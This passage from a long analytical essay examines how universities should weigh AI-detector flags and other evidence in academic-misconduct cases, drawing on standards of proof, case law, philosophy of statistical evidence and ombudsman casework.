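The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two possible errors. The table gives the threshold for three such ratios. It also shows, for two base rates, how strong the evidence as a whole must be to reach each threshold, measured as a likelihood ratio.

| Cost of a wrongful finding | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, base rate 10% | Likelihood ratio needed, base rate 50% |
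|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a missed violation | 50% | above 9 | above 1 |
| 3 times a missed violation | 75% | above 27 | above 3 |
| 10 times a missed violation | 91% | above 90 | above 10 |

The flag in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 40. At a base rate of 10%, that is enough to meet the first two thresholds but not the third.

If 100 students each have a 60% probability of having cheated, a university that finds against them all punishes about 40 innocent students, while one that clears them all misses about 60 violations. If the two errors are equally bad, the university should find against all 100. If a wrongful finding is three times as bad as a missed violation, the 40 wrongful findings are as bad as 120 missed violations, so the university should clear all 100.

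William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The 91% threshold fits this remark if it means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The actual ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted would depend on the evidence in a court's cases, so a court using the threshold would not necessarily produce a ratio of ten to one.

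Nobody can measure W and M precisely, but a university can ask what affects them. The most obvious factor is the penalty. Under Adelaide University's procedure, the standard outcome for inappropriate use of AI is a reduced mark for the assignment, possibly zero, which is much less harmful than expulsion. However, a student who acknowledges the misconduct can get a milder outcome, while refusing to take responsibility is a reason for a harsher one. An innocent student who truthfully denies the charge may therefore get a heavier penalty than a guilty one who admits it, and W should include that possibility. M also varies, since failing to catch a nursing student who can't calculate a drug dose could be far worse than failing to catch a chatbot-written paragraph in a reading diary.

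The formula also implies that a panel could be sure enough to deduct marks but not sure enough to expel. Courts, however, normally treat a fact as having happened once the party with the burden of proof has met the standard. In *Re B*, Lord Hoffmann described this as a binary system in which a fact has a value of either one or zero. A university that follows the same approach and finds a breach with 55% confidence will choose the penalty as though the breach were certain.

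### Should expulsion need more?

The argument for a higher standard rests on how much harm a wrongful expulsion does. An expelled student can lose years of work and the fees already paid, and an international student may have to leave the country. On the balance of probabilities, a university could expel a student it thinks has a 45% chance of being innocent. If a wrongful expulsion is three times as bad as letting a guilty student stay, the panel should be at least 75% sure of guilt. Lord Kerr, who dissented in the English inquest case, saw nothing incongruous in requiring more proof for a particularly serious conclusion, according to 12KBW's *R (on the application of Maughan) (Appellant) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner*.

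Defenders of the ordinary standard can reply that a missed violation is also serious. Employers and patients rely on qualifications, and honest students lose out when others get the same degree by cheating. Universities also can't search a student's home or compel a chatbot company to hand over its records, so a much higher standard might leave them unable to prove many cases unless the student confessed. English courts can decide on the balance of probabilities whether a father abused a child, so it may seem strange to require more certainty from a panel deciding who wrote an essay.

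The comparison with the courts is weaker than it looks. In a care case, a wrong decision may leave a child with an abuser or take a child from an innocent family. Both errors are terrible, so a threshold near 50% makes sense. There's no reason to assume that expelling an innocent student and clearing a guilty one are similarly serious. Courts also have independent judges, cross-examination and powers to obtain documents, which university panels mostly lack.

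The argument from limited powers has a similar weakness. Universities' limited powers explain why they often have weak evidence, but weak evidence doesn't make a wrongful expulsion any less harmful. Students usually have even less power, since they can't make a detector's maker explain a score. Thomas Lancaster, a computer scientist who has studied academic misconduct for 25 years, argues that such opaque scores make the balance-of-probabilities standard harder to apply and push universities towards vivas and other methods that take more staff time. Limited powers would justify a lower threshold only if a higher one let so many students go unpunished that cheating spread, which would make each missed violation more harmful.

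Protecting the qualification is a better reason, but it doesn't necessarily support expulsion, because a university can refuse to pass a student until they have repeated the work under supervision. So for the decision to expel, M is only the extra harm of imposing a lesser penalty instead. That harm may be small for a first, disputed accusation of using a chatbot, but large for a medical student who has repeatedly faked clinical records.

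The stronger case is therefore for keeping the balance of probabilities for findings that lead to a lower mark and requiring more certainty before expulsion. Rothstein's objection still applies, since panels may disagree about what "clear and convincing" means, but American courts have used the phrase for decades without giving it a number. The University of Adelaide instead uses one standard and requires stronger evidence for severe penalties. This avoids a new label, but panels still have to decide how strong the evidence must be. Adelaide University uses the balance of probabilities for every outcome, including expulsion, and its procedure does not require stronger evidence for severe penalties.

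### The question a reviewing court asks

A panel must decide whether the student probably broke the rules. A court that reviews the decision usually asks whether the university followed a fair procedure, applied the right rules and reached a conclusion that a reasonable panel could have reached on the evidence. This test is called the standard of review. New York courts, for example, ask among other things whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious, and English courts ask whether it was irrational.

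The test is more lenient towards the university because reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence. If a panel puts the probability of cheating at 60% and the judge would have put it at 40%, the judge should let the finding stand as long as both views are reasonable. The burden also shifts to the student, who is now challenging a decision and normally has to show what was wrong with it. A judgment in the university's favour therefore doesn't mean that the court thinks the student cheated.

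Judges show this restraint because the rules give the decision to the university, whose staff know the subject and may have questioned the student in person. If courts decided every case afresh, a university hearing would also count for little.

*Briginshaw* shows how much a court's deference can depend on the trial judge having seen the witnesses. The case was an appeal, and courts can usually examine the facts more closely in an appeal than in a review of a university's decision. Even so, Dixon would ordinarily have expected the trial judge's view of the facts to prevail. He thought the husband was in an unusually favourable position because the judge had said he saw nothing in the witnesses' demeanour that counted against any of them. By the same reasoning, a court has less reason to defer to a panel that decided a case on paper, from an essay and a detector's report, although it may still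 defer to the panel's academic expertise.

Courts defer much less to universities on the standard of proof itself. If a panel asked only whether the student might have cheated, or made the student prove their innocence, it made a legal error. A judge can correct that error without deciding who wrote the essay, often by sending the case back to the university, where the student may face a second hearing over the same work.

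## Can a detector's result prove a case on its own?

Many universities forbid their staff to find a student guilty on a detector's score alone. Turnitin's guide for instructors, *Using the AI Writing Report*, also warns that the company's model can misidentify human writing as AI-generated and should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions". The risk of false flags can't be the only reason for the rule, because some of the institutions that apply it also think their detector is very accurate.

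### What the rule forbids

Some places apply the rule more strictly than others. The University at Buffalo's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* requires instructors to report a case once they think dishonesty is more likely than not, and adds that their evidence "must include more than just the Turnitin AI-detection report". The same page calls Turnitin "highly reliable". This is hard to reconcile with the demand for further evidence, since a highly reliable detector ought to be able to show that dishonesty is more likely than not.

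Buffalo's rule limits what can support a finding, but an instructor can still open a case because of a flag. The ABA Journal describes a Buffalo senior accused of cheating on three assignments because of Turnitin's results. She proved she hadn't cheated, then started a petition that gathered more than 1,000 signatures against the software.

The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* requires staff to have evidence from sources other than the detector before they even make an allegation. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore goes further and has told its staff that scores and flags are not evidence of a violation at all, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026).

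Instructors don't always follow these rules. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Washington State University's vice provost Bill Davis (2026) reported that the university's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in 33% of the AI-use accusations that reached them between 2023 and 2025, because the instructor had submitted a detector's result without any supporting evidence.

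That figure shows that many instructors took a case to a hearing with nothing the board could act on. Some of the students in those cases may well have used a chatbot, so the figure is not the share of accused students who were innocent. Davis doesn't give the number of cases, and cases that reach a hearing are probably not typical of how instructors use detectors.

The rule also doesn't specify how much extra evidence is enough. Buffalo's list of other signs includes falsified citations and a student's inability to explain the work, which are quite different from a detector score. But its advice on spotting AI also mentions "formulaic prose", and the detector may have flagged the essay for the same quality. An instructor who adds "it reads like ChatGPT" to a Turnitin report technically complies with the rule but has learned very little beyond the detector's result.

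### Switching the detector off

WSU cancelled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis gave three reasons: the detector produced false positives, students who said they had been wrongly accused were distressed, and students couldn't see the report before their instructor did. He calculated that if Turnitin falsely flags 1% of essays, it probably wrongly flagged about 1,485 of the 148,547 assessments it analysed in autumn 2024. The number would be somewhat lower if some of those assessments were AI-written.

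In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), some teachers objected to the cancellation, pointing out that the university already prohibited the misuse Davis complained about. They had found the detector useful for deciding which essays to compare with a student's earlier writing, especially in online courses with a lot of written work. The reply conceded that faculty generally don't rely on the software alone and that they should have had more notice, but it defended the cancellation because of false positives and the complaints they produced.

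The teachers have a point, since a flag that only prompts someone to look more closely does limited harm. But judging by the hearing figures, a significant number of instructors apparently didn't look any further. A university in that position can train its staff better or remove the tool. Removing it is cheaper and more certain to work, but it means some cheating goes unnoticed.

Other universities have raised concerns besides accuracy. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites bias, the price in US dollars and its own tests, in which the detector more than once labelled human writing as 100% AI. NTU, which will switch its detector off on 31 December 2026, also says detectors can't distinguish misconduct from the responsible use of AI that its curriculum requires. It has given all staff and students access to AI tools and thinks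 running a detector at the same time sends mixed signals. NTU penalised three students for using AI in 2025. It didn't tell CNA whether a detector had contributed to any accusations, or whether it would reopen old cases.

A few decisions to turn detectors off have little to do with accuracy. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) mentions trust, clarity and better assessment, but not false positives. The University of New England in Australia turned its detector off in February 2026 because it had reorganised its assessments. Students there can now use AI freely in learning tasks, and they do the tasks that certify their ability under controlled conditions, so even a perfect detector would be unnecessary.

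Universities that keep detectors mostly say the score is one input among several. Singapore Management University takes this position, according to CNA's *SUSS drops AI detector as more Singapore universities question reliability of such tools* (2026), and so do some of the South African universities in ITWeb's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Melbourne makes a fuller case, arguing that much of the criticism is about poor free tools and that Turnitin could train its detector on roughly two decades of student writing. Turnitin reported that in its own 2023 tests, the detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents and falsely flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019. The detection rate in particular has probably changed with newer chatbots.

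### Does the rule rest only on error rates?

A working group at Mount Royal University in Canada argues in its *Advisory* (2026) that a detector's score can't meet the balance of probabilities. One of its arguments uses an example from *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), in which a detector flags 90% of AI essays and 1% of human ones. The probability that a flagged essay is AI-written could then be below 50% or above 95%, depending on how many students use AI, which the university doesn't know.

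The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion very well. With those error rates, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written falls below 50% only if fewer than about 1.1% of all the essays are AI-written. If 10% are, the probability is 91%. With Turnitin's figures, as quoted by Melbourne, it passes 50% once 0.8% of the essays are AI-written. Hardly anyone teaching today would guess that only one essay in a hundred involves a chatbot. The university doesn't need to know the exact rate if a flagged essay is more likely than not to be AI-written at every plausible rate.

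If a detector's error rates are right for the students in question, a flag often makes it more likely than not that AI wrote the text. Whether they are right is very uncertain, because companies may have tested their detectors on writing unlike that of a university's own students. But a better detector would weaken this objection, and the rule against relying on a detector's result alone would then need another justification.

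One such justification is that some courses let students polish their English with a chatbot, so a detector can correctly flag the work of a student who broke no rule. A more accurate detector would not change that. This argument is decisive for many courses, but it does not apply where the rules forbid all use of AI.

Bassett and colleagues also object that nobody can verify a detector's output, and that false positives look exactly like genuine cases. A mistaken eyewitness can also look exactly like a correct one, but a lawyer may expose the mistake by asking how far away she was standing and whether it was dark. A student who asks why a detector gave her essay a score of 90% usually gets some highlighted sentences and no reasons.

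### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether a high probability is enough to prove a case. L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, invented the best-known example in 1977. In a version with rounder numbers, 1,000 people watch a rodeo for which the organisers sold only 100 tickets, and nobody knows who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator at random. There is a 90% probability that he didn't pay, but most people feel that he shouldn't lose. If that probability were enough, the organisers could use the same evidence to win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 100 who bought tickets.

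In a similar example, a bus forces a car off the road at night and the driver can't tell which company it belonged to. The Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses on that road. Again, most people wouldn't make the company pay on that basis. They probably would if an eyewitness said the bus was blue, even if tests showed she identified bus colours correctly only 90% of the time. The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 case in which the highest court in Massachusetts refused to hold a bus company liable on little more than evidence that it was the only one licensed to run on the street.

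The psychologist Gary Wells tested this intuition in experiments published in 1992. Participants thought the company was about equally likely to be responsible whether the evidence was a witness or traffic figures. But they were much less willing to find it liable based on the traffic figures, so they were evidently not just comparing a probability with a threshold.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the bus was blue, its colour caused the witness to say so, whereas the accident had no effect on the company's share of the traffic. A detector does fairly well by this standard. If a chatbot wrote the essay, its authorship explains the wording, and the wording produced the score. The connection is absent when the flag is false, but the same is true when a witness is mistaken.

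David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012. They asked whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. They call this sensitivity, a separate meaning from the detection rate that the word also describes. If the spectator had bought a ticket, the organisers would have had practically the same sales figures, whereas if the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so. They connect the test to incentives, because if a court would hold the spectator liable whether or not he paid, the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

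A good detector passes this test for most students in a course that bans AI, because it would probably not have flagged an essay they had written themselves. It fails for a student whose own prose regularly looks like AI writing, and a panel can't tell from an average false positive rate which kind of student it is dealing with. The detector also does badly in a course that allows AI polishing. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that a chatbot had only rewritten, so it might have flagged the student's essay even if they had stayed within the rules.

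Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, says that evidence gives "normic support" to a claim if we would need to explain how the claim could be false despite the evidence. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was red, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie. But if the spectator did buy a ticket, there is nothing to explain, because he was just one of the 100.

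This is probably the hardest test for a detector. Some false flags have an explanation, such as the simple vocabulary of someone writing in a second language. But if the maker set the threshold so that 1% of human essays exceed it, some innocent students will always be flagged, and one of them can say that she is just part of the 1%. It is unclear whether that counts as an explanation, and Smith's account doesn't obviously settle the question.

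All three accounts make a detector's flag look like better evidence than the rodeo figures, because the software has examined this student's own text. The base rate, however, depends on what other students did. With the weakest detector in the earlier table, a flagged essay has a 50% probability of being AI-written in a class where a tenth of the essays are, and a 90% probability in a class where half are. A panel that relied on the base rate would be treating the student rather like the spectator at the rodeo. Using a higher base rate for international students because more of them use AI would be even worse. But eyewitness evidence also has to be combined with an estimate of what was likely beforehand, so the need for a base rate can't be a reason to ignore flags altogether.

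Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, who defended a probabilistic view of legal proof in 2019, think courts should accept accurate statistics. Refusing to act on a 90% probability means being wrong nine times out of ten, and it seems perverse to prefer a witness who is right 70% of the time because she saw something. Courts already accept some evidence whose force is mostly statistical. In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the English Court of Appeal held that a DNA match from a crime scene could be enough for a case to go to the jury without other evidence. The chance of a random match in that case was one in a billion, far lower than any error rate a text detector has achieved.

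This reply works if the only aim is to reduce the total number of errors, but it also matters who suffers from them. If market share were enough to prove liability, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every unidentified accident on the road, including the 10% caused by its competitors, who would pay nothing. Detectors may concentrate errors in the same way, since a student with an unusually predictable style could receive false flags throughout her degree.

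The philosophical debate therefore gives universities reason to be cautious about base rates and about students whose writing style is more likely to be flagged. It doesn't show that a detector's result can never prove who wrote a text. A better reason for the rule against relying on a detector's result alone seems to be that a score is hard to contest in practice.

### Why breath tests and speed cameras are different

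The law lets some machの results prove a case almost on their own. English drink-driving law, for example, uses two kinds of breath test. Police use a small device at the roadside, and a positive result works much like a flag and can justify an arrest. At the police station, the driver gives two breath samples to a more elaborate machine, and the prosecution must use the lower reading. A court can convict on that reading without any evidence that the person was driving badly.

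A machine's alcohol reading can prove a drink-driving case partly because the offence is having more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the body, which is what the machine measures. Because the test takes place after the driving, Parliament told courts to assume that the driver's alcohol level was at least as high while driving, unless the driver proves that they drank afterwards. No detector of AI writing measures "unauthorised assistance", and universities have no comparable law that lets them presume misconduct from AI text.

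Alcohol concentration also exists independently of any breath-testing machine, so a laboratory can prepare a sample with a known concentration and check whether the machine gives the right number. The government approves each type of device before police can use it as evidence, and the machine at the station measures a known sample before and after the driver's breath. Developers can test an AI detector on essays of known origin, but this gives an error rate for a collection of texts and doesn't check the result for one student. No public body approves detectors for use in misconduct cases.

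Calibration records matter because courts can use them to decide whether to admit a machine's readings. In 2018 the Supreme Court of New Jersey excluded readings from breath machines that a police sergeant had calibrated without the required thermometer, a decision that affected more than 20,000 tests. Many of the readings were probably correct, but the state couldn't show that it had followed the procedure that made them trustworthy.

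A second breath sample can reveal a problem with the first, but running an essay through the same detector twice can't, because the software would examine the same words and probably repeat the same mistake. If the company has updated the software in between, the score may change without anyone knowing which version was right. For example, Turnitin changed the design of its English model in October 2026, so an essay from September might get a different score now.

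Some speed cameras produce evidence that anyone can check without trusting the radar. The Gatso, an older camera common on British roads, measures speed by radar and then takes two photographs a fixed time apart, with painted lines on the road to show how far the car has moved. If the car travels 10 metres in half a second, its speed is 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. By contrast, an English court can't convict someone of speeding solely on one witness's uncorroborated opinion that the car was going too fast.

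Even a speed camera usually proves only that a particular car was speeding. The law requires the car's owner to say who was driving, and refusing is a separate offence. A university has no similar power to make a chatbot company identify who wrote a prompt.

Drivers can also contest a breath-test reading. The prosecution has to give the defendant the printout in advance, and the defendant can require the officer who signed the certificate to come to court. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1987), the House of Lords held that a driver could challenge a reading with any relevant evidence, including evidence of how little they had drunk. Such challenges are difficult in practice, and many drivers plead guilty, but a court has to consider them.

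A university could copy some of this by keeping its detector's version and threshold fixed, testing the detector on its own students' supervised writing, and giving students the full report. These steps would make the score much better evidence in a course that bans AI completely. They still wouldn't provide a second, independent measurement of the same essay, so the university would have to get independent evidence from somewhere other than the finished text.

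## How should a school or university investigate a flagged piece of work?

A university that can't base its case on a detector's score has to find out how the student produced the work. The OIA's *Casework note* is a short guide to doing this fairly in England and Wales. The ombudsman published it on 15 July 2025 with summaries of six complaints, according to Times Higher Education. It upheld two complaints in full and one in part, and rejected two. The sixth was settled.

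The OIA looked at whether the university had followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision, but did not decide who had written any of the essays. The OIA says students are often dissatisfied because the university hasn't fully explained its conclusion or given them a fair chance to answer the evidence. Most of what the OIA criticised would have been unfair even if the detector had been right, although Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, treats the cases as the predictable result of unreliable detectors.

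Six summaries chosen for their lessons can't show how often universities make mistakes. The OIA's *System under strain highlighted*, which covers its work in 2025, reports that its AI casework has not grown rapidly. This may be partly because many universities respond to a first or minor breach by teaching the student rather than punishing them, which leaves the student with little to complain about.

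### What the student should hear first

An email saying only that Turnitin found AI writing is not a proper allegation. According to the University of Bath's *What role may GenAI play in academic misconduct or poor academic practice?* (2026), unauthorised use of AI is a way a student may commit one of the university's recognised offences, not an offence in itself, so a notice there has to name the offence as well as the tool. A high score may also reflect AI use that the student disclosed, according to UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026).

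The OIA wants universities to work out whether they suspect all or part of the submission, and to say what in the work raised the suspicion. A useful notice might give the student specific points to answer, for example that the marker thinks a chatbot wrote the 900-word literature review, that the assignment instructions forbade this, and that two of the articles the review discusses don't seem to exist.

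The university shouldn't change the accusation halfway through. If it starts by alleging unauthorised AI use and comes to suspect that a tutor wrote the essay, the student needs a chance to answer the new charge before anyone rules on it. The OIA's *Academic misconduct*, a page of tips for universities, warns against adding suspected offences at the last minute.

The student should get the detector's report with the notice, but a percentage and some highlighted sentences are hard to answer. The OIA's *Part A*, its general guidance on academic discipline, recommends also sharing the academic's own analysis of the report. The student can then reply to a person's reasoning, for instance that the highlighted paragraphs are the ones with no connection to the lectures. The university should also share any essays it used for comparison and any file data. In *Role-specific guide to promoting academic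 integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, written for the Australian higher education regulator, Awdry (2026) says the student should see the same evidence as the decision-makers. She would also exclude ambiguous evidence unless someone explains its limits.

The OIA asks for sufficient notice of meetings but does not set a number of days. A student needs time to find old files and an adviser, but a long delay makes it harder to remember how the essay was written. RNZ (2025) reports that one student at Australian Catholic University was told a ten-week wait was "well within the timeframe allowed". To reduce this problem, a university can write to the student as soon as the concern arises, ask them to save every version of the file and note down how they worked, and hold the meeting later. A school could do the same with a phone call to the parents and a short written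 record.

### Who investigates

A first conversation with a member of staff can resolve simple cases, as long as someone keeps a record. For a formal investigation, the OIA recommends an investigator with no previous involvement and expects their report to include conclusions. Awdry instead wants a neutral report that sets out the evidence and leaves any opinion on guilt to the decision-maker. Her approach seems better when a separate panel decides, because the panel would otherwise start with a colleague's verdict.

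A new investigator will still know about the flag. Grundy, in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, argues that a case which starts from a flag is contaminated throughout, and compares it to the American rule that keeps unlawfully obtained police evidence out of court. The comparison doesn't work very well, because that rule exists mainly to deter police from breaking the law, and a false flag is a mistake rather than a breach of anyone's rights. A student's drafts are also just as informative whatever led the university to ask for them.

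Grundy's practical proposal is more convincing. He suggests that markers write down their own concerns before they see the AI report. If a marker noted beforehand that the essay ignored the set question and cited an unknown book, the university has an observation that the score can't have influenced. Writing these notes adds almost no work when the marker reads the essay first anyway.

### Drafts and file data

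The version history that Google Docs and similar programs save is often the best evidence available, because it records the writing process. It may show an argument changing over two weeks as the student moved or abandoned paragraphs, or it may show 1,500 finished words appearing in one minute. Staff at a Massachusetts high school relied partly on a version history in the dispute behind *Harris v. Adams*.

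A replay of the revisions can show how text appeared over time and whether the writer typed or pasted it, according to *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing environment that records how people work with AI. Keystroke logs also record the timing of each key. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Crossley and colleagues used such logs to separate authentic essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy. People transcribing typed in long unbroken runs, with short pauses and few revisions. But the method detects copying of any kind, so a student typing up their own handwritten draft may look much like one copying from a chatbot. Most universities also won't have these logs. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes them as data from controlled digital writing environments, whereas an ordinary version history may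 have only a snapshot every few minutes.

A pasted block in a document's edit history may come from a chatbot, the student's notes, or another file in which they wrote the section. The investigator should ask to see that file. A plausible edit history isn't conclusive either, because a student who expects scrutiny can retype a chatbot's essay slowly and make some changes along the way.

The OIA recommends explicitly asking for notes and drafts, which gives an innocent student a chance to clear themselves. But a student with no drafts may have written over the same file, and a request for evidence can become a demand. Students at Australian Catholic University handed over their search histories because they feared having to repeat a unit. The burden of proof was formally on the university, but RNZ reports that one of the students, a trainee paramedic, produced dozens of pages of evidence against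 a single report that labelled 84% of the essay as AI-written.

File metadata, the information that a program stores with a document, is weaker evidence than a version history. It can include the author's name, the date of creation and the total editing time. If the recorded author is someone other than the student, the university has good reason to ask who that is, but the student may have borrowed a laptop or reused a friend's template. An editing time of four minutes also looks suspicious, but it could mean that the student wrote the essay in another program and pasted it into Word to submit it. The OIA therefore advises universities to tell the student what they think the metadata shows and to let the student respond.

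### What a viva can test

A viva mainly tests whether the student understands the work, not whether they wrote it. A student who can't explain the central argument of an essay submitted last week gives investigators good reason for suspicion. But a student can have a chatbot write an essay and study it carefully the night before the viva, and one who wrote every word can still do badly because of nerves, poor spoken English or the passage of time.

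Questions about how the student did the work are often more useful than questions about the subject. An examiner might ask where the student found a particular source, what they cut, or why they put the sections in that order. A student who did the work may have forgotten a definition but still remember that the library copy was missing and that they had to change the topic.

The international student who received a zero after a delayed viva had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and believed the rules allowed this because English was not their first language. The OIA found the complaint justified for several reasons. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva and had not invited the student to respond in writing or discuss the allegation in person, although its own procedures required this. The examiners asked about the subject but gave the student no chance to explain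 how they had done the work. The decision-makers relied on the viva alone, so they did not consider everything they needed to. The university then rejected the appeal without properly addressing the student's point about Grammarly.

That point could have decided the case, because Grammarly can do anything from correcting a comma to rewriting whole passages with generative AI. The panel needed to know which functions the student had used and what the course allowed. The detectors tested by Karr and colleagues flagged many human-written abstracts after AI polishing, so the student's use of Grammarly might have explained the flag, whether or not the course allowed that use.

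Awdry gives the viva more weight. She says that a university may find misconduct if it has evidence-based reasons to think the student didn't do the work, and if the student also can't answer questions about its content and how it was produced. The two positions are compatible if those reasons are strong and separate from the viva. If the only reason is a detector's flag, Awdry's approach comes close to what the OIA criticised, and a university would do well to follow the OIA.

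### Comparison with earlier work

An essay that is far better than a student's other work, or in a completely different style, may deserve an explanation. The OIA's guidance says that a member of staff who claims this should support it with examples from the student's other work. One earlier essay is a poor sample because students improve, get help from writing centres and write differently in a timed exam. The student may also have used a chatbot for the earlier work, in which case a close match is not evidence in the student's favour. Awdry notes that a switch from American to British spelling may just mean that an international student is learning the local form.

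A student with autism denied using AI and gave the university details of their planning and notes. They could not attend the panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement, so the panel considered their written evidence and compared the essay with their other work. It found misconduct and gave a mark of zero. The OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay itself and had not relied only on the detector, but it found the complaint justified because the panel had not properly considered the planning material and had used comparison essays that the student had not seen.

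The student could also point to an earlier essay that the same software had flagged and that the university had agreed was written without AI. One earlier false flag doesn't prove that the new one is false, but it suggests that the detector's false positive rate may be higher for this student than on average. A panel that ignores it leaves out information specific to the person it is judging.

### Invented references

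Chatbots sometimes cite books and articles that don't exist. An invented reference is attractive as evidence because a panel can check it in a way that it can't check a detector's score. But people made such mistakes before chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that early studies of academic publishing had already found them, usually caused by carelessness.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented either. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers. The first search found no match for 4.9% of them. After the researchers removed non-academic items and corrected badly extracted titles, only 1.54% were still unmatched, and they then searched for those on Google Scholar. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. Zhao and colleagues attribute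 the increase to chatbots, and estimate that the four collections they studied would contain about 147,000 hallucinated references from 2025. They don't claim to know which individual references are hallucinated, but a panel has to determine that for the references in a student's list.

The type of error in a reference can help investigators distinguish a copying mistake from an invented source. A student copying from a real article may get the year wrong, but it is much harder to explain a title, authors and journal that have never appeared together. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a study of 100 hallucinated references in papers from a 2025 AI conference, each of which had several details wrong. The study looked only at references already thought to be hallucinated, so it doesn't show how often careless people make several errors in one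 entry.

Even an invented reference doesn't show who wrote the essay. Awdry points out that a student may write the text and have AI produce only the reference list, or may add sources that they never used. Either may break the rules, but not necessarily the rule cited in the notice. A list with no invented references proves little in the student's favour, because hallucination rates vary widely between language models. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* mentions another study in which they ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

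One postgraduate said they had probably recorded some references wrongly because they had used so many sources. They gave the university the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still treated the fake references as a strong indication of AI, failed the student on the module and capped any resit mark. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown why it found the student's evidence unpersuasive. The university accepted that its decision lacked detail and offered to consider the case again, and the student settled the complaint.

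The university had reason to take the references seriously, but it could also test the student's claim that the errors were careless. Carelessness was a good explanation if each faulty entry resembled a real source that the student had demonstrably used, but a bad one if the "correct" sources had nothing to do with the sentences that cited them.

### Admissions and other accounts

The clearest admission among the six cases came from a student who told the examiners in a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation. The student hadn't referenced the material or disclosed the AI use on the university's required declaration. The dissertation received a mark of zero, and the student complained that they had received no credit for honesty or effort. The OIA found the complaint not justified. Besides the admission, the university had considered draft notes and the student's written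 and spoken responses. It had a clear policy on AI, which the student knew about from a previous misconduct process.

An admission may not prove misconduct. A student who says "I used AI" might mean a permitted spelling check, and an innocent student may admit a breach because the penalty for confessing is lighter. The investigator therefore has to establish which tool the student used, on which passages and for what purpose, and check that use against the assignment's rules.

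Sometimes a reported admission was never made. In the complaint that the OIA found partly justified, the university reported that the student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. According to the full transcript, the student said they had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university's panel had found unauthorised AI use and collusion. It made the student retake the module and write a reflective essay, and the university said it would lower their overall degree mark by 10%.

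The OIA thought the finding of collusion was reasonable, since an external tutor had given more help than the proofreading policy allowed. But the university had not shown what evidence led to its conclusion about AI. It hadn't asked for notes and drafts, though its own procedures required this, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for a non-native speaker. Each allegation needs its own evidence, because proof of collusion doesn't prove AI use.

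In the sixth case, an MBA student ran the feedback on their dissertation through a detector, which indicated that AI had written part of it. The university replied that the markers had used a set template. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The OIA found the complaint not justified, and thought it reasonable to give more weight to the staff member's account of how they had marked the work than to the detector. By the same logic, a student's detailed account of writing an essay can outweigh a detector score, and drafts and notes can support that account.

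### How the evidence combines

Panels often have a flag and other evidence that conflicts with it. They can use likelihood ratios to weigh the two roughly. In the earlier example, a flag with a ratio of 40 turned odds of 1 to 9 into 40 to 9, a probability of 82%.

Suppose a student with a flagged essay produces a version history that shows it growing over two weeks. Half of the students who write their own essays could produce such a history, let's say, but only 5% of those who submit a chatbot's essay could. The history is then ten times as likely if the student wrote the essay, so the panel divides the odds of misconduct by 10. They fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. On the balance of probabilities, the university has to clear the student, even though a good detector flagged the essay.

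Lacking such a history is much weaker evidence of misconduct than having one is of honest work. On the same figures, 50% of honest students and 95% of the others would have none, a ratio of only 1.9, which raises the probability of misconduct from 82% to 89%. If the course had required everyone to write in a program that saves versions, and 90% of honest students could therefore produce a history, the ratio would be 9.5 and the probability 98%. This is a good reason to tell students at the start of term to keep their drafts, but it doesn't justify holding missing drafts against students who were never told to keep them.

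A second detector may add little if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that, among 1,000 essays, the first detector flags 80 AI essays and 18 human ones, and the second flags 72 of those 80 and 9 of those 18. The second detector then flags the AI essays at only 1.8 times the rate of the human ones (90% against 50%), so its flag raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 82% to 89%. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the ratio would be 40 and the probability would be over 99%.

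| Evidence added to the first flag | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 82% |
| Convincing version history | 1/10 | 31% |
| No version history, none required | 1.9 | 89% |
| Flag from a second detector with similar mistakes | 1.8 | 89% |
| No flag from that second detector | 1/5 | 47% |
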